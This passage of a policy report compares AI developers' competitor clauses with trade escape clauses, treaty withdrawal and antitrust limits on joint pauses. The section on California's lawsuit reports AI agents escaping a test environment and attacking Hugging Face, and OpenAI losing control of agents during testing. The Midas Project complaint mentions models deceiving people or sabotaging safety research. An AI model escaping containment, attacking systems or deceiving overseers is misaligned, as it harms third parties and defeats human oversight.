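WTO members can bring a case fairly easily. In a dispute over bananas in the 1990s, the Appellate Body allowed the United States, which exported hardly any bananas, to challenge the EU's import rules. Private companies cannot bring cases, so a steelmaker that loses sales to a foreign safeguard has to persuade its own government to complain.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives rivals, users or the public a right to challenge its use of a competitor clause. Someone who thinks either company has misjudged the evidence can write to it or criticise it publicly. If a company wrongly announced that a rival's safeguards were weak, the rival might have an indirect remedy, since American law lets businesses sue over false advertising about their products. Such a case would concern the damage to the rival's sales, and a court could decide it without asking whether the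 company should restore its own safeguards.

Employees have more opportunity to object than outsiders do. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously, and a board member is among those who can receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. But Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

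### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties when a developer breaks its published framework, but anyone can send the office an allegation or publish one.

The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, as reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, its first model with that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

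OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it had no definitive test and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

Each side can cite part of the framework. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the danger from a model with High cybersecurity capability. But its list of required safeguards for such a model includes protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use and does not repeat the condition about autonomy. A lawyer for Encode, another safety group, found the text unambiguous.

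The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling or penalty over the model seems to have followed. So nobody outside OpenAI has settled what the passage means. Phrases in OpenAI's competitor clause, such as "rigorously confirm" and "meaningfully increase", are at least as open to dispute, and they are also outside the framework that SB 53 now requires the company to follow.

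### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over a different matter. That July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

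The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. The court has not yet tested the allegations. If California succeeds, the case could show that a government can hold a company to safety claims made outside any legally required framework. That would matter for competitor clauses, which companies have so far put in their voluntary policies.

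California's dispute with OpenAI over evidence may be just as relevant. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. According to the state's account in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If an attorney general struggles to establish what happened inside a company even with subpoena power, a competitor without it can expect to learn much less.

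### New audits and penalties

Other governments are adding their own checks. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

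At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) calls it a self-regulatory framework. Reuters (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

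None of these measures appears to single out competitor clauses. The table shows how each might apply to one, and it also includes the yearly review that Anthropic commissions under its own policy.

| Check | Who carries it out | How it might reach a competitor clause |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | If the clause is in the legally required framework, or the company makes a false statement about using it |
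| RAISE Act | New York state | If the clause is in the framework that the company publishes under the law |
| SB 315 | Independent auditors, from 2028 | If the audit covers a document that contains the clause |
| White House Accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Unclear until the standards appear |
| Anthropic's procedural review | A third party, about once a year | By checking that the board and the trust approved a report when required, but not whether the claim about rivals was correct |

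An auditor could still make a competitor clause harder to misuse. Even in a narrow audit, the auditor might ask for the file supporting the company's claim about a rival, and executives who expect that request have a reason to compile a proper one. But an auditor working for one company has no right to inspect another. It could find that OpenAI had followed its procedure and documented its reasoning without being able to tell whether the rival's safeguards were weaker.

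### How far the two models transfer

The trade model needs a judge whom the party invoking the escape clause did not choose and cannot overrule. Companies have no such judge, but a developer could create a partial substitute by promising not to lower a safeguard under its competitor clause until an outside reviewer had found its explanation reasoned and adequate. The developer could revoke this promise as easily as the rest of its policy, unless it put the promise in a contract or a government required it.

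The duty to explain a self-judged decision carries over to firms more easily, because both companies already promise some public explanation when they rely on a rival's conduct. Anthropic's arrangement is more open than a typical treaty withdrawal in one respect, because at least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, though staff must still protect confidential information.

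The duty is weaker for companies because their audience knows less. NATO governments could compare the American accusation against Russia with their own intelligence, while most readers of a company's statement would have only what the company and its rival chose to publish. The rival is best able to correct a false claim, but it may prefer to keep its safeguards confidential.

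## What it costs to use the clause

Making a party give up something valuable to use an escape clause can discourage weak claims, even if nobody rules on whether the party was right to use it. A government will then suspend an obligation only when it badly needs relief. Under Article XIX of the GATT, a government that does so must compensate its trading partners or face retaliation. Neither has an obvious equivalent when an AI company lowers its safeguards, so any deterrent has to come from somewhere else.

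### The Rosendorff–Milner model

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models how much a government should have to give up to use an escape clause. Two countries trade over many periods and set their trade barriers anew in each one. Each government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of its own firms, which want high barriers at home and low ones abroad. The firms' political influence rises and falls unpredictably. A government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other government faces or what either will face later.

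In any one period, each of two governments does best by raising its tariffs while the other keeps its tariffs low. If both raise them, both do worse than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that expect to go on trading may cooperate anyway, because each knows that if it raises tariffs, the other will raise its own permanently. But this threat has to outweigh the strongest temptation that either government will ever face. Otherwise, one period of unusually strong temptation can end cooperation permanently.

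An escape clause lets a government under heavy pressure raise its tariffs for a period if it openly pays a cost, k, that the two countries agreed on in advance. It then returns to cooperation. The other government tolerates this because it may want to do the same one day.

What a government does depends on B, its gain from raising tariffs in the current period:

- If B is below k, it keeps its tariffs low.
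- If B is at least k, and k is no higher than a ceiling K, it pays k and escapes for one period.
- If B and k are both above K, it leaves the agreement.

The ceiling K is the value the government expects from future cooperation. Tariffs go up whether the government uses the escape clause or leaves the agreement, so its immediate gain is the same. It loses k if it uses the clause and K if it leaves, so the two losses are equal when k reaches K.

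For the same reason, no court has to collect the payment. A government that raised its tariffs without paying would lose the other government's cooperation, which is worth more to it than k. An international institution only has to tell each government whether the other has paid.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that B is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, that pressure on one government is independent of pressure on the other, and that K is 8. (In the full model K depends partly on k, but the example holds it fixed.)

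| Cost of escape (k) | How often each government escapes | How often both keep tariffs low | Does the agreement last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 periods in 10 | 4 periods in 100 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 periods in 10 | 49 periods in 100 | Yes |
| 9 | Never | 64 periods in 100, until one government leaves | Probably not: the chance that one has left within five periods is 89 per cent |

With a cost of 2, the agreement survives but achieves very little. If each escape does 7 units of harm to the other country, the escaping government gains less than the other country loses in five periods out of ten. A cost of 7 prevents those escapes but still lets governments use the clause when pressure is greatest. With a cost of 9, a government whose temptation rises above 8 would leave the agreement rather than use the clause.

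Rosendorff and Milner find both kinds of failure in agreements on exchange rates. Under the Bretton Woods system, set up after the Second World War, a country could devalue its currency if it faced a "fundamental disequilibrium". Nobody had defined this term clearly, and governments used the exception often. The later European Exchange Rate Mechanism became steadily stricter about such changes, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left it.

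Trade figures also suggest that governments prefer to restrict imports under rules that don't require them to compensate other countries. They invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but from 1970 onwards they used antidumping rules, which require no compensation, more than 2,000 times. Antidumping rules allow extra duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices. However, Article XIX also had the strictest standard of proof, so the figures can't show how much of the difference was due to compensation.

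### Pressure that does not pass

In the model, a government can return to cooperation because the pressure on it is likely to fall again. A race between AI companies might put every developer under strong pressure for years. To model this, suppose B ranges from 8 to 18 for both governments and stays there. With k still at 7, each government escapes in every period, and the temporary exception becomes permanent.

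Soon neither government would have a reason to pay. Paying was worthwhile because it preserved the other side's cooperation, but the other side would now be escaping all the time too. Each government would be giving up 7 units a period to stay in an agreement that no longer restrained either of them.

The parties could raise the cost to 15, so that each would again escape in three periods out of ten. But they would pay that much only if future cooperation was worth at least 15 to them. It might be, since a race that makes an AI disaster more likely also makes cooperation more valuable. The parties would still have to renegotiate a cost they had set for calmer times, while under the pressure that made it too low.

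Rosendorff and Milner note that their main result would hold if shocks hit both countries together, but they still assume that each period brings a new shock. Persistent pressure is therefore a more serious problem than shared pressure. Governments may even show more restraint when hard times are shared but temporary. Davis and Pelc (2017), in *Cooperation in Hard Times*, examined trade protection from 1996 to 2011 and found that a country in an economic crisis restricted imports less if its trading partners were in crisis too.

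They attribute this to fear of retaliation, which is more likely when many governments are looking for an excuse to protect their industries, and does more damage to a weak economy. International institutions also monitor new trade barriers, so a government can expect its partners to notice. After the 2008 financial crisis, only three of the eleven heaviest users of temporary trade barriers increased the share of imports those barriers covered in 2009.

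AI companies have less to fear from one another in this respect. If one company weakens a filter and its rival does the same, the first company may lose no sales, although the public faces two models with weaker safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades leading companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. But the companies do not have to tell the institute when they weaken a filter, whereas WTO members must report their safeguard measures to the WTO. The companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would bring harsh regulation on all of them, but each might hope that another will be the one to hold back.

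### Whether payment is what restrains governments

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc argues that the main restraint on abuse of escape clauses is that a government must convince others its circumstances are exceptional, rather than that it must compensate them. Pelc finds that compensation was common under the GATT only in the 1950s. Governments largely abandoned it after that, yet the trading system survived.

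Informal norms can strengthen this restraint. *A Brief Intellectual History of Flexibility in Law* (Pelc 2016) describes a recurring pattern in which people abuse a loose exception, a norm develops against using it, and formal reform often follows. In the nineteenth century, European leaders, including Bismarck, regularly cited "changed circumstances" to escape treaties they no longer wanted. The exception later became much narrower, and Hungary failed to meet its modern test in the Danube dams case. Pelc sees a similar pattern in how governments treat the GATT's security exception.

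This objection is strong against a theory that relies on compensation alone. It is weaker against Rosendorff and Milner's broader argument, because they also count the effort of proving injury and the political burden of restructuring an industry as costs. Still, Pelc's view is more encouraging for AI companies, because they can be required to justify themselves even though they have nobody to compensate.

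Simply stating that circumstances are exceptional would not be enough. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) shows that an escape clause that a government can use without giving anything up is worthless if only that government knows how much pressure it is under. Every government would claim severe pressure, and the exception would become the rule.

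They consider three ways to discourage false claims. A government that uses the clause could have to apply one fixed, high tariff, which it would not want unless the pressure was real. It could have to pay its trading partner. Or it could have to wait before using the clause again, as the WTO now requires, so that it would save the clause for a time of greater need.

### The cost of proof

Another approach is to make the government prove its claim. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models an agreement that lets a government set any tariff up to an agreed cap. To exceed the cap, the government must undergo an investigation that reveals how much pressure it faces. Investigations are expensive, so negotiators must choose between a low cap with frequent investigations and a higher cap that leaves the government more room.

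In practice, WTO members rely heavily on the room between their tariff caps and the lower tariffs they actually charge. In 2007 they had such room on 54 per cent of the product lines that Beshkar and Bond studied. Governments opened safeguard investigations on only about 0.4 per cent of the lines between 1995 and 2010.

The model implies that a loose cap works best when a country's tariffs do little harm to others. When they could do a lot of harm, a strict cap with verified exceptions is better. Cheaper verification also makes stricter caps worthwhile.

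Anthropic's 2026 rewrite moved towards the looser arrangement, with a modest fixed minimum and discretion above it. Beshkar and Bond's reasoning partly supports both sides of the dispute over that change. Outsiders would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe, which favours strict commitments with verified exceptions. But it is difficult to verify what a rival has done, which favours more discretion. An independent assessor with access to several companies would make verification easier, which would strengthen the case for a stricter policy.

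The burden of using the clause does not have to equal all the harm an escape causes, which would be almost impossible to calculate for an AI model. In *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar studies a system in which an impartial but fallible arbitrator decides how much an escaping government owes, and finds that the best level of compensation is less than the other country's full loss. Trade compensation usually takes the form of new barriers, which are wasteful in themselves, so the arbitrator should allow only enough to discourage unjustified escapes.

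Flexibility may also lead governments to promise more in the first place. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, compared countries that had domestic antidumping laws, and could therefore use the WTO's main flexibility provision, with countries that did not. Those with the laws were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs. The results held after a statistical correction for the possibility that countries adopt such laws because they already plan to open their markets. Baccini and co-authors also found that regional and bilateral trade agreements with deeper commitments tend to contain more flexibility.

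These findings support the insurance argument for escape clauses, although antidumping duties also take effort to use, because a government has to investigate before it can impose them. It is too early to tell whether company policies follow the same pattern. Anthropic's history offers little support so far, since the company gave up its strictest commitments only sixteen months after broadening its competitor clause.

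### What a company pays

Exporting countries bargain for tariff cuts, but nobody bargained with OpenAI for its safeguards. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard after a rival's release, the public would bear most of any added risk, and OpenAI's policy would give the public nothing in return. The rival has granted OpenAI no concession to withdraw in response. It could lower its own safeguards further, but that too would mainly hurt the public.

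A competitor clause assumes that a rival is at fault, but outsiders can rarely check this. A cost for using the clause would therefore be useful for the reason Bagwell and Staiger give, which is that a company with a sound case would be more willing to bear it than one looking for an excuse. The cost may still seem unfair to a company responding to somebody else's carelessness. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, by contrast, the escaping government is under pressure at home and its partner has done nothing wrong.

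Anthropic's 2024 clause came closest to naming a payment because it promised to invest in lobbying for regulation. But the company did not specify an amount, and it might have lobbied anyway.

The other costs depend on how people react. Journalists, officials and researchers may criticize a company that publicly acknowledges using the clause. Employees who joined because of its safety policy could protest or leave. Customers could switch to a competitor, but they have less reason to when the added danger falls on other people. A business that uses a model to write software may never notice that the model's protections against biological weapons are weaker, and may even like the change if the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

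Reputation can also favour restraint. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its release pause in November 2026. Investors evidently did not treat the pause as a disaster, though one movement in the share price is weak evidence of what a long delay would cost.

### Treaty withdrawal and Anthropic's rewrite

The evidence on what states lose when they leave a treaty is better. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) uses United Nations records of multilateral treaties to test whether other governments become less willing to cooperate with a state that withdraws. The records show 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state left while others remained bound. One departure makes others more likely, so Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

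Schmidt compared how often states ratified agreements with a country before and after it withdrew from a treaty. In the seven years after a withdrawal, the treaty's remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with that country than they otherwise would have. States outside the treaty showed no significant change.

This is surprising if reputation works by showing everyone that a state is unreliable, because withdrawals are public. Schmidt's explanation is that governments react mainly to their own experience. The remaining members have seen a partner abandon a shared commitment, and they have to deal with the consequences. When France left an agreement on the status of NATO forces in 1966, its allies knew of its plans beforehand but still reacted angrily. Withdrawals that attracted more public attention had a larger effect. Withdrawals from economic and security treaties also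 reduced cooperation on other subjects.

Anthropic's rewrite resembles a withdrawal more than the use of an escape clause, because the company permanently removed its commitment to pause. The reaction was strongest among people who had relied on the commitment. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's promises, and that their own view was rather negative until they studied the rewrite more closely. In November, Nolan described mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally, but by then the critics had nine months of other events to react to as well.

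Anthropic's critics have less power over it than treaty partners have over a state. A government can refuse to join the next agreement with a state that has let it down. A disappointed researcher can decline to work for Anthropic or stop defending it in public, but most of the company's customers never relied on its promise to pause. Some outside bodies, such as METR, also continued to work with the company.

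Nobody appears to have measured how many recruits, customers or partners Anthropic lost because of the change. Schmidt could compare 222 withdrawals with the behaviour of states that were not involved, but Anthropic made only one major retreat, in a fast-growing market where a loss of 8 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic visibly lost trust among a fairly small group, but there is no clear evidence that it suffered commercially.

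The effect on other companies may matter more. In later work, Schmidt finds that a withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty so that they can keep cooperating, although it makes reform harder elsewhere. AI companies have no shared policy to reform when one of them retreats. According to Williams and Freund, many modelled their policies on Anthropic's, so they may follow it in weakening their commitments.

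### OpenAI's conditions as a cost

OpenAI must acknowledge publicly that it is adjusting its safeguards because of a rival. This requirement is useful because a secret adjustment could not damage OpenAI's reputation, and Schmidt's results suggest that states suffer more for withdrawing from a treaty when the withdrawal attracts attention. But neither the clause nor the post that announced it, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, specifies how prominent the acknowledgement must be. A paragraph in a long technical document would attract much less attention than a statement by the chief executive.

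The acknowledgement could also shift blame to another developer. OpenAI would be announcing that the other developer had released or built a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, and that OpenAI's own safeguards remained stronger. Some readers might admire OpenAI's honesty and criticize the rival instead. A government using Article XIX gets no such benefit, because it has to admit that its own industry is struggling.

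A company also bears the cost once, while the relief may continue. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government bears the cost in every period in which it escapes. If an embarrassing announcement costs a company 20 units and lets it keep a lower safeguard for ten periods, the cost averages 2 units a period. In the worked example, governments facing a cost of 2 units a period escaped eight times out of ten.

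OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits how far the company can lower its own safeguards, and therefore how much it can gain by using the clause. This makes small reductions in safety less tempting when the rival is only slightly less careful. The limit is least useful when the rival has almost no safeguards, which is also when OpenAI has the strongest argument for using the clause.

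The largest burden may be gathering the evidence that OpenAI requires of itself. Doing this properly could take skilled staff a long time, much like the investigation in Beshkar and Bond's model. But the company decides how much evidence is enough, so it can do less of this work when it most wants to use the clause. OpenAI's conditions would probably deter casual use of the clause, but they seem too weak to deter a company that expects a large and lasting commercial gain.

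### Costs a company could set in advance

A company could promise to pay a sum for each month it used its competitor clause. The money could go to an independent fund for safety testing, and an outside trustee could confirm that it arrived. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lowering a safeguard is worth $10 million a month to the company when competition is mild and $40 million when it is severe. A monthly payment of $20 million would deter the company from using the clause when competition is mild but not when it is severe.

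The company might, however, delete the payment from its policy. If doing so cost it only $5 million in lost goodwill, it would rewrite the policy whether competition was mild or severe. This is a form of Rosendorff and Milner's ceiling, since a company will not pay more to use an exception than it would lose by abandoning the rule. The muted commercial reaction to Anthropic's rewrite suggests that this ceiling may be low, so a high price for using the clause would have little effect unless changing the policy were also costly.

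One solution is for the company to deposit a large sum in advance with a trustee, under a contract that releases the money to the fund if the company uses the clause without paying or weakens the policy without long notice. The company could still do either, but it would lose the deposit. The sum would have to grow with the company, since a payment that hurts a start-up may be trivial to a firm with billions in revenue.

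An escape clause can also impose non-financial burdens on whoever uses it. Under the GATT, a government that raises one trade barrier can compensate its partners by lowering another. A company that relaxed a filter could likewise commit to strengthening a different protection, for example by limiting the riskiest capabilities to customers whose identity and purpose it had checked. This would make using the clause inconvenient for the company and give the public some protection in return.

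The company could also adopt a waiting rule like the one Bagwell and Staiger analyse. Each use of the clause would expire after a fixed period, and the company could not use it again for the same safeguard until an equal period had passed. The rule would suit a brief emergency. But if the rival remained careless for years, the company would have to restore the safeguard while the danger it had cited was still present, and would be tempted to drop the rule.

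Companies can set themselves precise targets. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal on 6 October. But the goal was not binding, and missing it would have caused Anthropic only some embarrassment. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could go further by committing to minimum staffing or spending on such goals. A competitor clause could make that minimum rise automatically whenever the company used the clause.

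States can put pressure on each other by withdrawing something the other values, and none of these measures reproduces that pressure. AI companies could create it by exchanging promises, so that a company that lowered its safeguards without good reason would release its rivals from a commitment it cared about. This would require an agreement between competitors.

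## Antitrust limits on agreements between rivals

AI companies might break antitrust law by agreeing to release fewer models, whereas governments can legally agree to build fewer warships. Antitrust law protects competition by restricting what rivals can agree on. Lawyers use the term "output restriction" for an agreement between competitors to produce or release less, and a joint pause looks much like one.

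Antitrust law affects the escape terms as well as the pause. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France were free to agree on a new battleship limit. AI companies would need similar talks to agree on a common trigger or a date for restoring their safeguards, and notes of those talks could become evidence against them.

### The same bargain between states and between firms

The oil-exporting countries in OPEC openly agree to limit production. An American trade union sued them over the effect on prices, but in 1981 a federal appeals court declined to judge the acts of foreign governments. American oil companies had no such protection when they bought up surplus gasoline in the 1930s to raise its price. They argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved it. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 1940, holding that tacit approval gave them no immunity because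 Congress had not authorised the scheme. By the same reasoning, a voluntary commitment to the government, such as the White House Accord, would not by itself protect AI companies from antitrust liability.

Trade policy has exposed companies to this risk too. Some of the "grey area" deals that governments used in place of the GATT's escape clause relied on promises by exporters. Around 1970, Japanese and European steelmakers promised the US State Department, at its request, to limit their exports. A consumer group sued, and in 1973 a federal judge said the president could not exempt such an arrangement from antitrust law. An appeals court later removed that part of the ruling because the group had dropped its antitrust claim, but Congress still passed a provision in 1974 to protect the steelmakers.

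When Japan limited car exports in 1981, its government ordered manufacturers to comply, and the US attorney general advised that obeying the order was unlikely to violate American antitrust law. The order gave the carmakers more protection than the steelmakers had received from a government's request.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that acts alone does not violate it. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se (in themselves), whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

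Felstead argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available to AI companies, but that a court could easily see it as an output restriction. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) cites a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said that judges ordinarily treat limits on output as illegal per se.

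The Court made an exception in that case and applied the rule of reason, because sports teams must agree on some restrictions to have a competition at all. The college sports association still lost. AI developers would find it harder to qualify for this exception, since they can sell their products without agreeing on anything.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. The distinction is reasonable, but a company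 would take a considerable risk by relying on it.

The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million subscribers pay $20 a month and that an unlawful six-month pause makes the service worth 10 per cent less to them. Each subscriber loses $12, so together they lose $120 million, which a court would triple to $360 million. Any one of the companies that agreed to the pause could have to pay the whole amount. A large developer could afford that, but it would also face years of litigation and possible suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

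### A company's own pause

A company that decides by itself to stop releasing models has made no agreement. Anthropic's release pause in November 2026 seems to be an example. OpenAI could also strengthen a safeguard after studying a rival's published work, because companies are allowed to react to what they see competitors doing.

The competitor clauses described earlier also raise little antitrust difficulty, because each company wrote its own and decides alone whether to use it. A company that lowers its safeguards under such a clause can release models sooner, which would normally count as more competition under antitrust law. A company therefore faces less antitrust risk if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival than if it agrees with that rival to keep them.

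### A published promise to pause if others do

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay in 2026 about AI systems that could design their own successors. According to Felstead, the essay stated that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Eisenhower's 1958 offer to suspend nuclear tests was conditional in the same way. A company making such an offer must consider whether a court would treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

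The FTC has previously treated a public statement as an invitation to collude. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two main American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told stock analysts that Valassis would end a price war if its rival cooperated and would resume it otherwise. Valassis settled the FTC's case in 2006. The rival had not accepted, so there was no agreement that could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, but the FTC can also act against unfair methods of competition under the FTC Act.

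Delta and AirTran won another case, over checked-bag fees. AirTran's chief executive told investors in October 2008 that AirTran would strongly consider charging for a first checked bag if Delta did. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran soon followed. Passengers sued, and the litigation lasted until 2018, but the courts found too little evidence that the airlines had agreed on the fees rather than set them separately.

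Anthropic's statement is legally safer than Valassis's in some respects. It concerns safety, sets no date and says only what the company expects to do. It also explains a policy to the public, whereas Valassis gave its rival detailed terms that investors had little need to know. But a promise would have to be more precise to be useful to a rival deciding whether to pause, and that precision would add legal risk.

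OpenAI's charter contains an older conditional promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead argues that OpenAI could promise to stop competing without anyone's consent, but would presumably need the other developer's consent to assist it. OpenAI says it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", and carrying one out could violate Section 1. The charter does not say how to recognise a suitable project, so OpenAI may never have to keep the promise.

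### Parallel promises made after talks

Companies in a market with few sellers often behave alike without agreeing to. The Supreme Court noted in 1993 that such tacit coordination is not unlawful in itself. If one AI company paused and its rivals followed after reading the announcement, their similar conduct alone would not prove a conspiracy.

Private talks beforehand would weaken that defence. Judges also look for conduct that would make little sense for a company unless it expected its rivals to do the same. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement without direct evidence that they had discussed the plan with one another. The Court found it enough that each distributor knew the plan depended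 on the others and went along with it.

AI companies have made it easier to infer an agreement by arguing that a lone pause would be futile. Anthropic wrote in its essay that a lone pause would only "change who the front-runner is". If several companies then paused together after a private meeting, a plaintiff could ask why each had stopped worrying about being overtaken. The companies could answer that the danger had become serious enough to justify pausing alone, and a shared safety incident would support this. Their defense would be stronger if they had made and documented their decisions separately and had not discussed release dates.

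### A signed joint pause

A signed agreement removes any doubt about whether the companies agreed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work and notifies the other developers, which pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds.

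This scheme has most parts of a treaty, including a trigger, a judge and a condition for returning to normal. But the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would decide when they had to pause. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The cinema case also shows that competitors can conspire through a common intermediary.

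The Justice Department has treated a joint delay in technical progress as an antitrust problem at least once. In 1969 it sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed for years not to compete on pollution controls and to install new devices only on common dates. The carmakers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. Their alleged agreement made the public less safe, while a pause in AI development might make it safer. But both would remove the pressure on each company to move before its rivals, and a judge might have to decide from technical evidence whether a delay helped or harmed public safety.

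### The waiver request and the subscriber lawsuit

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the government to help with this problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing improvements in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

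The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei thought the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant joint testing and Amodei meant limits on the pace of development, which are much riskier under antitrust law.

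On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to competing products. They date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

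Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They present Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

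These statements may not be enough to show an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar conduct. Amodei asked for government help with this coordination, which suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on it. They could also all believe that slower progress would be wise without promising one another to slow down. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, but the weeks of work may have concerned testing or safeguards, not the pace of development. The plaintiffs must also show that a slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions.

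The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. The law generally protects such requests. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors may lobby together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition. Companies can therefore jointly ask for a law requiring them all to pause.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the complaint by early December. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Even if the case fails, other companies have seen that a public discussion of slowing down can lead to a lawsuit within a week.

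### Officials and antitrust experts

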